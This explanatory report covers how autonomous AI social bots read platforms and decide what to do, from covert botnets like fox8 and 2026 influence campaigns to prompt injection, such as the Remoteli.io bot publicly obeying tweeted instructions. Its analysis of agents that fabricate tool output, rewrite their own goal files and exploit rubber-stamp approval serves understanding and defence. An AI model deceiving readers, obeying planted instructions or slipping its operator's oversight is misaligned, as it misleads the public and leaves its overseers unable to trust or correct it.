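# Autonomous social bots: how far AI agents can act on online platforms without human direction

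## What an autonomous social bot is

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, wholly or partly. Social bots have existed for many years, and most are simple. Some post flood warnings or fix links in encyclopedia articles, while others pose as people to sell something or push a political line. Autonomous social bots are newer. An AI system runs the account. It reads what other people post, works out what to do, and then posts, replies or sends messages without a person directing each step.

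A bot, autonomous or not, does not have to be deceptive. *Human-machine social systems*, a 2024 review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, distinguishes open bots from covert ones. Wikipedia's bots are publicly tagged and run on published code, whereas Twitter's social bots mostly impersonate humans. The review cites estimates that 9 to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots.

### From scripts to agents

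In January 2020 record rainfall flooded large parts of Jakarta, and residents posted about it more than 20,000 times in the first week of the month. Peta Bencana, an Indonesian nonprofit that maps disasters, had a bot on Twitter (now X) to make use of these posts. According to X's developer site, the bot watched for posts that addressed @PetaBencana and contained a disaster keyword such as "banjir", Indonesian for flood. It replied automatically with instructions for reporting what the person had seen. TRT World's *How an Indonesian chatbot uses social media to manage disasters* quotes the reply: "Hi, I'm Disaster Bot. To report flooding near you, reply with #flood." The reports fed a live map, which people opened more than 259,000 times at the peak of the flood.

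The bot did all this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another. It was a scripted bot, the first of three generations. A scripted bot needs read access to fetch new posts and write access to publish replies. It follows a rule that a person wrote in advance, such as sending a set text if a post contains a certain word. A resident who describes rising water in words that are not on the list therefore gets no answer, while someone who tags the account and jokes about floods gets the same answer as everyone else.

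In the next generation of bots, the text is written by a language model, an AI system that produces text from text, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. If Peta Bencana had added one to its bot, the script would still pick out posts by keyword, but it would paste each post into a request ("write a short, friendly reply telling this person how to report a flood") and publish the model's response. The replies would vary and fit the person, but the script would still control when the bot posted, to whom and how often.

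An agent, the third generation, also chooses its actions. It is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The model itself can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "search for X" or "post this reply", that other software carries out. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model then produces its next request.

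If the flood bot were rebuilt this way, its operator (the person or organisation that starts an agent and sets its goal) could write just one line, "Help people in Jakarta report flooding." Without a rule for any of the steps that follow, the agent would fetch recent posts and find one about knee-deep water that contains no keyword. It would search the web for the latest reading from the nearest floodgate, ignore a joke, ask the resident who posted about the water for a photograph, and post a warning for the surrounding streets.

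*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent and compared two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's definition is more useful for social bots because it distinguishes newer bots from the scripted flood bot, which also accomplished a task independently but could not choose its next step.

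Agents of this kind are now easy to run. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, a free agent program that runs continuously on its user's own machine, takes part in Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. A scheduler wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist. Once the user has installed Moltbook's instructions, the checklist includes fetching another file from Moltbook's server and following its steps, which are to look at the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. The agent therefore still follows a script for when it checks the site and what kinds of things it may do there, but the model determines how it responds to what it finds.

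### The fox8 botnet

Bots that post model-written text came to wide notice in 2023, when Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that they named fox8. They found it because its operator had carelessly let some bots tweet ChatGPT's stock refusals of forbidden requests, in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI language model. Yang and Menczer searched for tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 containing the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 from 9,112 accounts.

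The two researchers checked a sample of 100 of these accounts by hand, and 76% looked like people passing on something ChatGPT had written. Among the rest, they kept seeing links to the same three websites, fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Across the full set, 1,140 accounts had linked to at least one of them. The sites posed as news outlets, but they took their articles from publishers such as Vox and Forbes and showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an internet address.

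The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. Many posted selfies copied from Instagram and elsewhere to look like real people. They followed one another, and a pair of them was about twelve times as likely to be linked by a reply as a pair from a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. Individually, the accounts looked ordinary enough that the bot detectors and text classifiers available at the time mostly failed to identify them.

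Their influence is less clear. Menczer wrote in Salon in 2026 that the accounts had tricked the platform's recommendation algorithm and gained significant numbers of followers. The original figures are more modest, with an average of 74 followers per account, about 14 of them other fox8 bots. Fox8 is good evidence that somebody connected ChatGPT to a thousand accounts, but much weaker evidence that the accounts influenced many people.

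Very little about fox8 was autonomous. On average, roughly a quarter of an account's output was original tweets and the rest was split between replies and retweets, a mix that varied far less between accounts than it does between human users. Yang and Menczer suspected that a single probabilistic program set what each account did and how often, while ChatGPT wrote the text. ChatGPT's refusals are consistent with this. Of 1,205 self-revealing tweets, 81% came from requests for harmful or hateful content. This does not mean that 81% of the botnet's output was hateful, since harmful requests are the most likely to trigger a refusal. Another 12% came from requests that the model was unable to fulfil. In one, ChatGPT apologised that it could not browse Twitter to read the tweet it was supposed to answer. An agent with read access would have fetched the tweet, but here a script seems to have requested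 a reply from a model that had no tool to look anything up, then published the apology.

Yang and Menczer predicted that operators would filter out the refusals or move to open models without safeguards, and that bots would start to use generated images. They also wrote that bots might become fully autonomous, able to process what they come across, make their own decisions and use tools such as APIs and search engines. Two open-source agent programs of the time, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, already made it straightforward to connect such an agent to a Twitter account.

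Three years on, Yang and Menczer's forecast about autonomy has largely come true. OpenClaw agents routinely fetch web pages and post to Moltbook. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* reports that US officials and security researchers have described covert campaigns in 2026 in which hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines, and in most cases the people running them had switched off the safeguards. The investigators traced campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and two more to private Israeli companies, one of which, IntelEye, said it had been testing the safety of AI models. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts.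 Much of this account rests on officials who would not give their names, so the details deserve some caution, but the overall pattern matches the forecast.

### Three questions about human direction

The officials said that these campaigns ran with "minimal human interaction". That could mean that nobody wrote the posts, or that nobody read them before they went out, or that nobody was watching at all, and these are quite different situations. Human direction is the part people play in setting an agent's goal, approving its acts, and watching and stopping it. It helps to ask about each part separately:

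1. Who set the goal?
2. Who approved each act?
3. Who could see the agent and stop it?

A bot can have a lot of freedom over its goals while a person still controls many of its actions. One example is Terminal of Truths (also called Truth Terminal), an X account that became famous in 2024 when a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts made it a millionaire on paper. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that its creator, Andy Ayrey, let the model post about whatever it liked, and that it began promoting an invented religion. But Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which posts it would reply to, and the model could use its money only through him.

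An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook is nearly the reverse. Its routine never requires the owner to approve a post, though the owner can see the machine it runs on and switch it off. Its goal comes only partly from the owner, who chose to join Moltbook. The agent fetches a fresh instruction file from Moltbook's server each time it checks in, so whoever edits that file helps set the goal of every agent that reads it.

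Some commercial agents give the user little control beyond setting the goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, including Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, which both operate a web browser for the user. Once the user gives either of these two agents a task, there is no easy way to step in until it finishes.

Nobody approved the scripted flood bot's replies one by one, so on the second question it was as independent as any agent. But nobody would call it autonomous, because Peta Bencana had written every reply beforehand. The lack of approval matters more when the goal leaves more for the bot to decide. "Send this sentence to anyone who writes banjir" leaves it nothing to decide, while "help people report flooding" leaves a lot and "sway opinion in American cities" leaves more.

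An agent's operator can stop it, and sometimes the platform or the developer can too. The platform can suspend the agent's account if it notices it. The developer, meaning the company or group that made the language model, can cut off an operator who uses the model through the developer's servers, but not one who has downloaded an open-weight model. This is one reason the choice of model in the 2026 campaigns matters.

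### Levels of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to put agents on a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the best developed one for the purposes of this report. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and its five levels are named for the user's role. The paper illustrates the levels with an agent that writes a research report. For the flood agent, they would look roughly like this.

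| Level | The user's role | The flood agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator: plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent for help | Suggests a reply when a volunteer opens a post |
| L2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Drafts a plan that the volunteer edits; the two divide up the posts |
| L3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Works through the posts, and asks which districts matter most |
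| L4 | Approver: steps in only when the agent is stuck or an act is consequential | Replies on its own, but asks before alerting the emergency agency |
| L5 | Observer: can read the log and press an emergency off-switch | Does everything itself |

("Operator" in the table means a user who drives every step, which is narrower than the usual sense of whoever set the agent running.)

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. The same is true of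 the scripted flood bot, if it counts as an agent at all, which partly explains why it seemed such an awkward case above.

The scale mostly answers the second of the three questions, which it does in fine gradations. It touches on the third at L5, where the off-switch is the only control left. It barely addresses the first, because at every level a user has made the initial request. Feng and colleagues allow that user to be another AI agent, so an agent could be at L1, under close direction at every step, with no human involved. The scale also covers only the user and the agent, leaving out the platform that can suspend a social bot and the people who read the bot's posts.

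Approval is also a weaker check than it seems if the approver has stopped paying attention. Feng and colleagues warn that users at L4 may fall into rubber-stamping, which an agent whose aims differ from its user's could exploit to win approval for risky actions. Their proposed test would run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add human involvement one level at a time until the agent succeeds often enough. This would not detect rubber-stamping, because it measures the least involvement an agent needs rather than how much a busy owner gives it day to day.

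When Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to their 30 agents, most covered a range of levels. Chat assistants that wait for the next prompt were rated L1 to L3, and browser agents L4 to L5. People design business agents step by step, at L1 or L2, and then deploy them to run at L3 to L5, where an incoming email can start one with nobody present. The same product can therefore have different levels depending on how it is set up. Four of the 30 agents could run autonomously and had no documented way to stop them. As documented, these four go beyond L5, because Feng and colleagues' fully autonomous agent has an off-switch. The Index draws on public documents rather than tests, so some of the four may well have a switch that their makers never documented.

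## How agents gather information from platforms and web search

Whatever an agent learns about X or Reddit reaches the model through its working text, the text the model receives as input each time it runs. How information gets into that text determines what the agent can react to, how quickly it can react, and who else can influence it.

### One round of reading

Each round of the flood agent's work starts with a timer, such as OpenClaw's half-hourly check, or an event, such as a notice that somebody has mentioned the account. The software then runs the model with its instructions, a list of tools and perhaps some notes from earlier rounds. The model produces a tool call for recent posts about flooding in Jakarta. The software sends the request to the platform's API with the operator's access key, gets back records containing each post's text, author and time, adds them to the working text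 and runs the model again.

Suppose one of the posts warns that a floodgate is about to overflow. The model writes a query and sends it to a search tool, which usually returns a list of titles and addresses with a line or two from each page. The model picks one or two results, and a fetch tool downloads those pages, strips out the menus and returns the text, or an extract if the page is long. The model needs this text before it can compare the post with the official water level.

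No person chose the query, picked the results or decided which extract to keep. An owner who approves every reply typically doesn't see how the agent researched it, so approval often provides less oversight than it appears to.

If a platform has no suitable API, or the operator prefers not to use it, the agent can work through a browser. The software loads a page and passes its text or a screenshot to the model, which responds with clicks, scrolling and typing. This is slower than using an API and can fail when the layout changes, but it reaches most of what a logged-in person could read. It also makes the agent harder to identify, because API requests carry a registered developer's key, while a browser session looks much more like an ordinary visitor's.

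Either way, the agent reads only a sample, because a busy platform produces far more text than fits in its context window. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 108 papers, notes that single agents often struggle in changing environments where they must track context, use outside memory and adapt their choice of tools all at once. A social network during a flood is one such environment.

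### Polling, live streams and connectors

An agent that polls checks the platform repeatedly for new items. Polling is simple, but the agent can be late by as much as the gap between checks. With a 30-minute timer, it might find a resident's report of rising water half an hour after it was posted. RSS feeds, which list a page's newest items, are an old way to poll, and a convenient one because software can check them without logging in. With a live stream, the platform instead sends each new item as it appears, either over a connection that stays open or to a web address the operator has registered (a webhook).

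Platforms also limit how many requests software can make. According to Data365's *Reddit API Rate Limits in 2026*, Reddit allows each approved client on free access 100 queries a minute, averaged over ten minutes to allow short bursts. An agent that checked 50 communities once a minute would use half of this allowance. The limit therefore hardly affects a single bot, but it is a serious obstacle to copying the whole site.

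Programmers used to write a separate connector for every pairing of an agent with a service. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives these connectors a common format. A small program called a server lists a service's functions, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. The agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model requests a function, the server translates the request into a call to the platform's API. An operator can therefore add a new platform without rebuilding the agent. The protocol does not give anyone more access, however, because the server still needs a valid key and the platform's limits still apply.

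### What each platform lets software read

X sells its data by the item. X charges $0.005 for each post it returns and $0.010 for each user profile, and a new post delivered by webhook also costs $0.005. It normally charges only once for the same item within a day, so frequent polling does not multiply the bill. At these prices, the 20,000 posts about the Jakarta floods would cost $100 to read. Posts that mention the developer's own account cost just $0.001 each, which makes it five times cheaper to answer people who address the bot than to search for strangers to approach. (X prices posting separately.)

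X's pay-per-use pricing is recent. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that developers previously had to choose between flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000. Small bots are now much cheaper to start, but X caps pay-per-use accounts at 3 million post reads a month, which cost about $15,000, and bots that need more must use an enterprise plan. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells access to social media data, found the per-item prices unchanged in October 2026 and noted that the cap had risen from 2 million.

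Reddit is closing its public API, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. Reddit stopped taking new access requests on 31 October 2026 and set 13 November as the end date for its RSS feeds. On 12 January 2027 it will start cutting off apps that have not registered or answered its messages, and in March it will cut off the rest. Developers can move their bots to Devvit, Reddit's own app platform, or negotiate a commercial agreement. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October. Moderators who used RSS for alerts have a replacement on Devvit, but according to Reddit's changelog, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), people who followed other communities by RSS do not.

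Meta's APIs for Facebook and Instagram mainly serve businesses that run their own pages, and they let ordinary developers read little beyond the accounts they manage. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers.

Bluesky and Mastodon are designed to be far more open. Bluesky publishes a live stream of the network's public posts, which any program can read without paying or logging in. Mastodon consists of thousands of independently run servers that share the same API, with a default limit of 300 requests every five minutes. Each server's administrator decides how much a visitor without an account can see, so an agent's access varies between servers.

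### Why access narrowed after 2023

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for its API. *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of the users who left as a result, reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave the rise of language models as the main reason, since AI companies had been training them on Reddit comments for free. Fortune (2023) cites a developer who had heard from Reddit staff that the company was also concerned about server costs and the money it lost when people did not use the official app. Tech Monitor reports that the price of 50 million API calls rose from a few dollars to $12,000, soon after Twitter made a similar change.

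Reddit said it was restricting RSS in 2026 because the feeds were "a common surface for large-scale scraping and automated abuse", scraping being the automated copying of pages in bulk. But its data has also become more valuable. Clubic's *Reddit ferme le robinet du RSS* reports that AI products will need commercial deals to use the data, and that Reddit's revenue from sources other than advertising reached $43 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 24% in a year, though not all of that comes from data licences. Reddit probably wants both to keep bad bots out and to sell what used to be free, and the two motives are hard to separate.

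Small developers have had little assurance of continued access to Reddit. In 2023 Reddit CEO Steve Huffman said that moderation tools and researchers would keep free access. In August 2026 Reddit still promised to support limited public access, and The Next Web (2026) reported a $1 million programme to help developers move to Reddit's platform. Eight weeks later Reddit had set an end date for the limited access. GummySearch, a tool for searching Reddit discussions, had already announced that it would close because it could not agree a commercial licence.

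These restrictions work best against the social bot operators who cause the least concern. Reddit can see what an open bot requests with its registered key and can cut it off, but a covert agent that reads through a browser needs no key. Reddit is also trying to limit browser access. According to Clubic, it plans to restrict Old Reddit, the earlier version of its site, to logged-in moderators and to logged-in users who have visited it in the past 90 days. But it cannot block all browser access without also blocking the people who read the site that way.

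### How well agents understand what they read

*SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of agents as readers of social media. It tested 13 language models on 17,869 queries across eight tasks. The models all had the same eight tools, built to the Model Context Protocol, and a database of more than 9 million posts, mostly in English and Chinese, from X, Weibo and other platforms. Four tools fetched material (posts by place and time, posts by topic, a user's profile and posts, or the contents of a saved folder). Two picked out the posts or fact-checking reports most relevant to a query, and two grouped and summarised posts. None could publish anything.

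| Task | What the agent had to do | Best score out of 100 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection | Find the events people were discussing | 54.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Event summary | Build an account of an event as posts came in | 44.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Misinformation detection | Judge posts against outside reports | 51.0 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Behaviour prediction | Predict how a user would interact with a post | 67.0 | Qwen3-32B |
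| Emotion analysis | Predict a user's emotional response to a post | 45.9 | Kimi K2 |
| Comment simulation | Predict a user's comment | 58.3 | Kimi K2 |
| Recommendation | Choose content to suit a user | 63.3 | Qwen3-32B |
| Question answering | Answer questions about posts and users | 80.3 | Qwen3-32B |

For event detection, event summary and question answering, another language model compared each answer with a reference answer, while the other five scores are the percentage of correct answers. Despite this difference in scoring, the models did best on questions about the content of posts and users. They did much worse when they had to work out what was happening in a large, noisy collection, which is mostly what the flood agent has to do.

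Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 54.3, but Qwen3-32B came within half a point of it. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model small enough to run on an operator's own hardware, so an operator who used it to avoid a developer's oversight would have lost almost no reading ability.

The models were much better at using the tools than at answering correctly. DeepSeek-V3 completed 98.6% of its tasks but averaged only 51.4 for its answers. Some of the tool errors were small. For example, Kimi K2 searched for posts from Beijing between 7 and 8 a.m., and the tool saved 297 of them in a folder named after those times. The model then requested a folder with a start time of 7:05, which did not exist.

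All 13 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced the leading commercial ones. Google has gone from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4, OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2, and Kimi is now at K3.1. The scores are therefore probably a minimum for current agents. The test also did not use a live platform, where posts disappear, requests are limited and people write things to mislead bots.

### Guessing who somebody is from a username

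An agent may also look up the person it is answering. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only an X username, without using the X API, and asked for the user's age group, gender, social class and politics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and a browsing version of Llama 3 never refused, and they based their answers on posts, replies, bios and profile pictures.

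For the first test, the researchers created 48 accounts, one for every combination of four age groups, two genders, two political leanings and three social classes. GPT-4o wrote 30 tweets for each, and research assistants posted them over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts, which left 27. GPT-4o and o3 both got gender right 93% of the time. They got political leaning right 48% and 52% of the time, respectively, about what random guessing between liberal and conservative would achieve.

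The second test used 1,384 real accounts whose owners had described themselves in a 2018 survey.

| Attribute | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 options) | 78% | 79% |
| Age (4 options) | 72% | 90% |
| Social class (3 options) | 88% | 65% |
| Politics (3 options) | 59% | 42% |

Alizadeh and colleagues correctly describe most of these results as well above chance, but chance is a weak baseline for age and class. The "adult" category ran from 25 to 64, in a sample with a median age of 33, and "middle class" combined three of the survey's five classes. A program that answered "adult, middle class" for everybody would probably have scored well too, and the study does not include that comparison. The gender result is more convincing, because only 55% of the original survey sample were women, but the models may not have needed to read any posts to achieve it. They guessed gender about as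 accurately on suspended accounts, where only the name and picture remained visible, as on working ones.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that models could access X profiles without the API than that they could infer much from them. GPT-4o, o3 and Llama 3 are now obsolete, and a current agent that read a user's whole history would very likely do better. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that AI companies restrict the ability in public products and keep it for approved research, because influence campaigns could use it to choose and profile targets.

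### Missing, stale and planted information

When a tool fails, the agent may carry on as if it had worked. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing the tools' responses with error messages in 100 event-detection tasks. DeepSeek-V3 made up a response in 13% of the tasks and Kimi K2 in 7%. In those cases, an operator would have received a list of events that no post had mentioned. Alizadeh and colleagues saw something similar with Mistral. It answered their questions about users, but when they asked it to explain, it replied that it could not access individual accounts.

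A fox8 bot tweeted ChatGPT's apology for being unable to read a tweet, so anyone who saw the apology could tell that the bot had read nothing. When a bot invents an answer instead, readers can't tell from the answer that the bot failed to read the tweet.

Search results can also be out of date. In pilot tests on their own X profiles, Alizadeh and colleagues found that new posts took 24 to 48 hours to become available to most models. That delay hardly matters for guessing someone's age, but it could lead the flood agent to report the previous day's water level during a flood. This is a good reason to read urgent posts through an API or stream and use web search for background.

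Other pages are deliberately false, and some of their publishers seem to be targeting AI systems. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) discuss the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the network publishes for web crawlers, the programs that collect text for language models, to get false stories into future models' training data.

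Planted pages can reach an agent more quickly through a search tool, since the agent can read them the day a search engine lists them. Duplication also helps here, because an agent that checks a claim by looking for a second source may find the same article on another domain and count it as confirmation. The risk is probably greatest for obscure claims, which few honest pages cover. However, the evidence about Pravda concerns its purpose. The design of the sites is a good clue to their intended audience, but it does not measure how often models repeat their claims.

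### Prompt injection

A web page with false information can mislead an agent about the world. Someone can also change what the agent tries to do through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

Prompt injection works because the operator's goal, a resident's post and an extract from a web page all reach the model in one working text. Software can label the parts, and developers train models to give outside text less authority, but the model still has to distinguish instructions from information, and it sometimes fails. Alizadeh and colleagues describe earlier research in which web page instructions hidden from human readers could override what a model had received before, and in which attackers used search engine optimisation techniques to influence what models did with the results.

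Social bots are unusually exposed to malicious instructions because they are built to read messages from strangers. In a well-known early case, Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, had a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reply to people with cheerful remarks about remote work. In September 2022, Twitter users discovered that the bot would publicly follow instructions they put in a tweet. Hundreds of people joined in, getting it to make absurd claims and threats, and the bot soon went offline.

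The damage was slight because the bot could only reply. An attacker can do more with an agent that can also read private messages, open files or spend money, and Alizadeh and colleagues warn that an injected instruction could extract sensitive information that the agent came across earlier. Operators can reduce the risk by giving the agent that reads strangers' posts as few other permissions as possible, or by requiring a person's approval before it does anything consequential.

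The owners of Moltbook's agents agreed to let the site's instructions steer the agents. With prompt injection, a stranger who has never had access to an agent's settings can set its goal for a few minutes without the owner's consent.

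## How agents decide what to do next

Once the flood agent has a resident's post and the official water level in its working text, it can reply, ask for a photograph, post a public warning, search again or do nothing. The decision is the model's output, which is either a tool call or a message that it has finished.

### The decision loop

Most agents repeat a cycle like this one:

```
on each wake-up, repeat:
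    observe:  read new posts, messages and tool results
    recall:   load the standing instructions and relevant notes
    choose:   run the model to get the next action
              (if it is "do nothing", stop until the next wake-up)
    act:      carry out the action
    record:   save the action and its result
```

As a formula, the "choose" line is

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid g, m_t, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $g$ is the goal, $m_t$ is what the agent has in memory and $o_t$ is its latest observation. The policy, $\pi$, gives each possible action a probability, and the symbol $\sim$ means that the software draws one action according to those probabilities. For a post about knee-deep water, the policy might give 60% to replying with instructions, 25% to asking for a photograph and 15% to doing nothing.

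The probabilities come from how a language model writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model gives every possible option a probability, and the software picks one. A tool call is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of those tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before acting, and a small difference early in that reasoning can lead to a different action.

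An agent can therefore respond differently to the same post on another day. If it does something harmful, running it again may not reproduce the act, so an investigator needs the log of the original run.

Anyone who can write to an agent's goal, memory or observations can change what it is likely to do next. The operator writes the goal, strangers write most of the observations, and the agent writes much of the memory. On Moltbook the strangers are other agents, so the agents influence one another's choices.

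### Standing instructions, memory and silence

According to OpenClaw's public documentation, an agent's goal and memory are ordinary text files in a folder on the user's machine. One file describes the agent's character and limits, another explains how it should work, and a third lists what to check each time the agent wakes up. The software copies the main files into the working text when a session starts. A user can change how the agent behaves by editing a sentence in these files, without programming or retraining.

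The agent can edit the files too. In its template for the character file, OpenClaw invites the agent to revise the file over time and asks it to tell the user when it does. After a few months, the agent may have partly set its own goals. Users have to open the file and read it to know whether this has happened.

The model retains nothing from one run to the next, so anything the agent needs later has to be saved to a file. OpenClaw agents keep dated daily notes and a separate file for long-term memory. When a session grows too long for the context window, the software prompts the agent to save what matters and then replaces the older text with a summary.

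The model therefore largely decides what information its later runs will have. If the flood agent notes that a resident is reliable, it may take that resident's next joke seriously. It may record a false claim without its source and later treat it as fact. Notes also make prompt injection more serious, because an injected instruction that the agent copies into them can last far longer than the session in which a stranger planted it.

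OpenClaw wakes the agent every half hour to run a check, and users can also schedule jobs for exact times. No model runs between wake-ups, so the agent doesn't monitor the platform or decide whether to act during that time.

An agent also needs a way to do nothing. Developers train language models to answer, but a bot that answered every post it read would be a nuisance. At a routine check, OpenClaw prompts the model to return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The software discards this acknowledgement, so the user sees no message. ElizaOS, another open framework for building agents, can have the model decide, before it writes a reply, whether to respond, ignore the message or stop taking part in the conversation.

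An agent's silence is hard to supervise because an owner who sees no message can't tell whether the agent judged that nobody needed help or overlooked a post from someone who did. An approval step doesn't help, because there is no action to approve.

### How engagement figures can steer an agent

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and running an agent normally doesn't change them. The agent can still adapt through its notes or the software around the model. Platform APIs usually return the number of likes, replies and reposts with each post, so the agent can record how much engagement its own posts get.

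Suppose the flood agent tries two styles of reply, sending 50 of each. One gives plain instructions for reporting a flood, and the other opens with "How deep is the water where you are?"

| | Plain instructions | Opening question |
|---|---|---|
| Trial messages | 50 | 50 |
| Flood reports received | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| Share of the next 1,000 messages | 10% | 90% |
| Expected reports, if the rates hold | 10 | 180 |

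Favouring the question brings in 190 reports, compared with 150 from an even split. The agent keeps sending some plain instructions because the first result could well have been luck. Even if the two styles worked equally well, a gap of five or more reports would appear in about one such trial in five. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and websites have long used similar rules to choose headlines and advertisements.

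Software can apply the rule exactly, but an agent that only reads in its notes that questions got more replies will follow the rule more loosely and may abandon a good style after two bad results.

What the agent counts matters more than how it calculates the total. If it counted replies instead of flood reports, a frightening message that started arguments might score highest, and the agent would gradually send more messages like it even though nobody had asked it to frighten people. The operator usually chooses the measure, but the platform's ranking also influences what the agent pursues, because posts shown to more people tend to collect more likes.

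Each part of this process works, but there is much less evidence that deployed social bots run the whole of it unaided, choosing what to vary, measuring the response and adjusting their behaviour. The fox8 accounts kept to a nearly fixed mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Schroeder and colleagues make the plausible forecast that swarms, groups of agents that coordinate towards a shared aim, will test many messages at once and spread the most successful ones between accounts. Pooling results would help because an account with 74 followers, the fox8 average, gets so few reactions that it could take months to tell two styles apart, while a thousand such accounts together could do it in days.

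### Small error rates and many actions

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a task requires $n$ correct steps, the agent completes the task with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

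The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next, and that errors can't be corrected. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

A coding agent can often fix a mistake before anyone uses the code, because a failed test shows that something is wrong. A social bot has fewer chances to correct a mistake before it affects people. It can delete a false flood warning, but some people will already have read it and perhaps left home.

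On the other hand, much of a social bot's work consists of separate actions rather than a chain of steps. If the agent sends one resident a bad reply, the next resident can still get a good one. The important measure is then the number of bad acts, which depends on scale. Suppose that 10,000 accounts each take 20 actions a day and make one serious error per 1,000 actions. Together they would take 200,000 actions and make an average of 200 serious errors a day. The owner of any one account would see an error only about once in 50 days, and might reasonably conclude that the agent didn't need monitoring.

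If people had to approve every act, 200,000 approvals at ten seconds each would take about 556 hours, a day's work for some 70 people. At that pace, reviewers would probably approve many acts without properly checking them.

The average is 200 errors a day whether or not the errors are independent, but independence affects how much the daily count varies. If the errors were independent, nearly every day would have between 150 and 250. Accounts that run the same model and read the same false page are likely to make errors at the same time, so there could be weeks with hardly any errors and then thousands in an afternoon.

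Test results suggest that agents' errors do cluster on particular tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports results for an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR normally runs each task six times. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, where trying again did not help, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a separate coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six identical results.

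### What current agents can do

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, runs the agent on the same ones, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, so it does not show how long an agent can run unattended. Peta Bencana's script, for example, could run for years without being able to do anything difficult.

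In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A 50% success rate is low for an account that speaks to the public. If failures came at a steady rate per hour of work, an agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. This conversion is rough because failures cluster by task.

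Tasks with no clear right answer remain harder for AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

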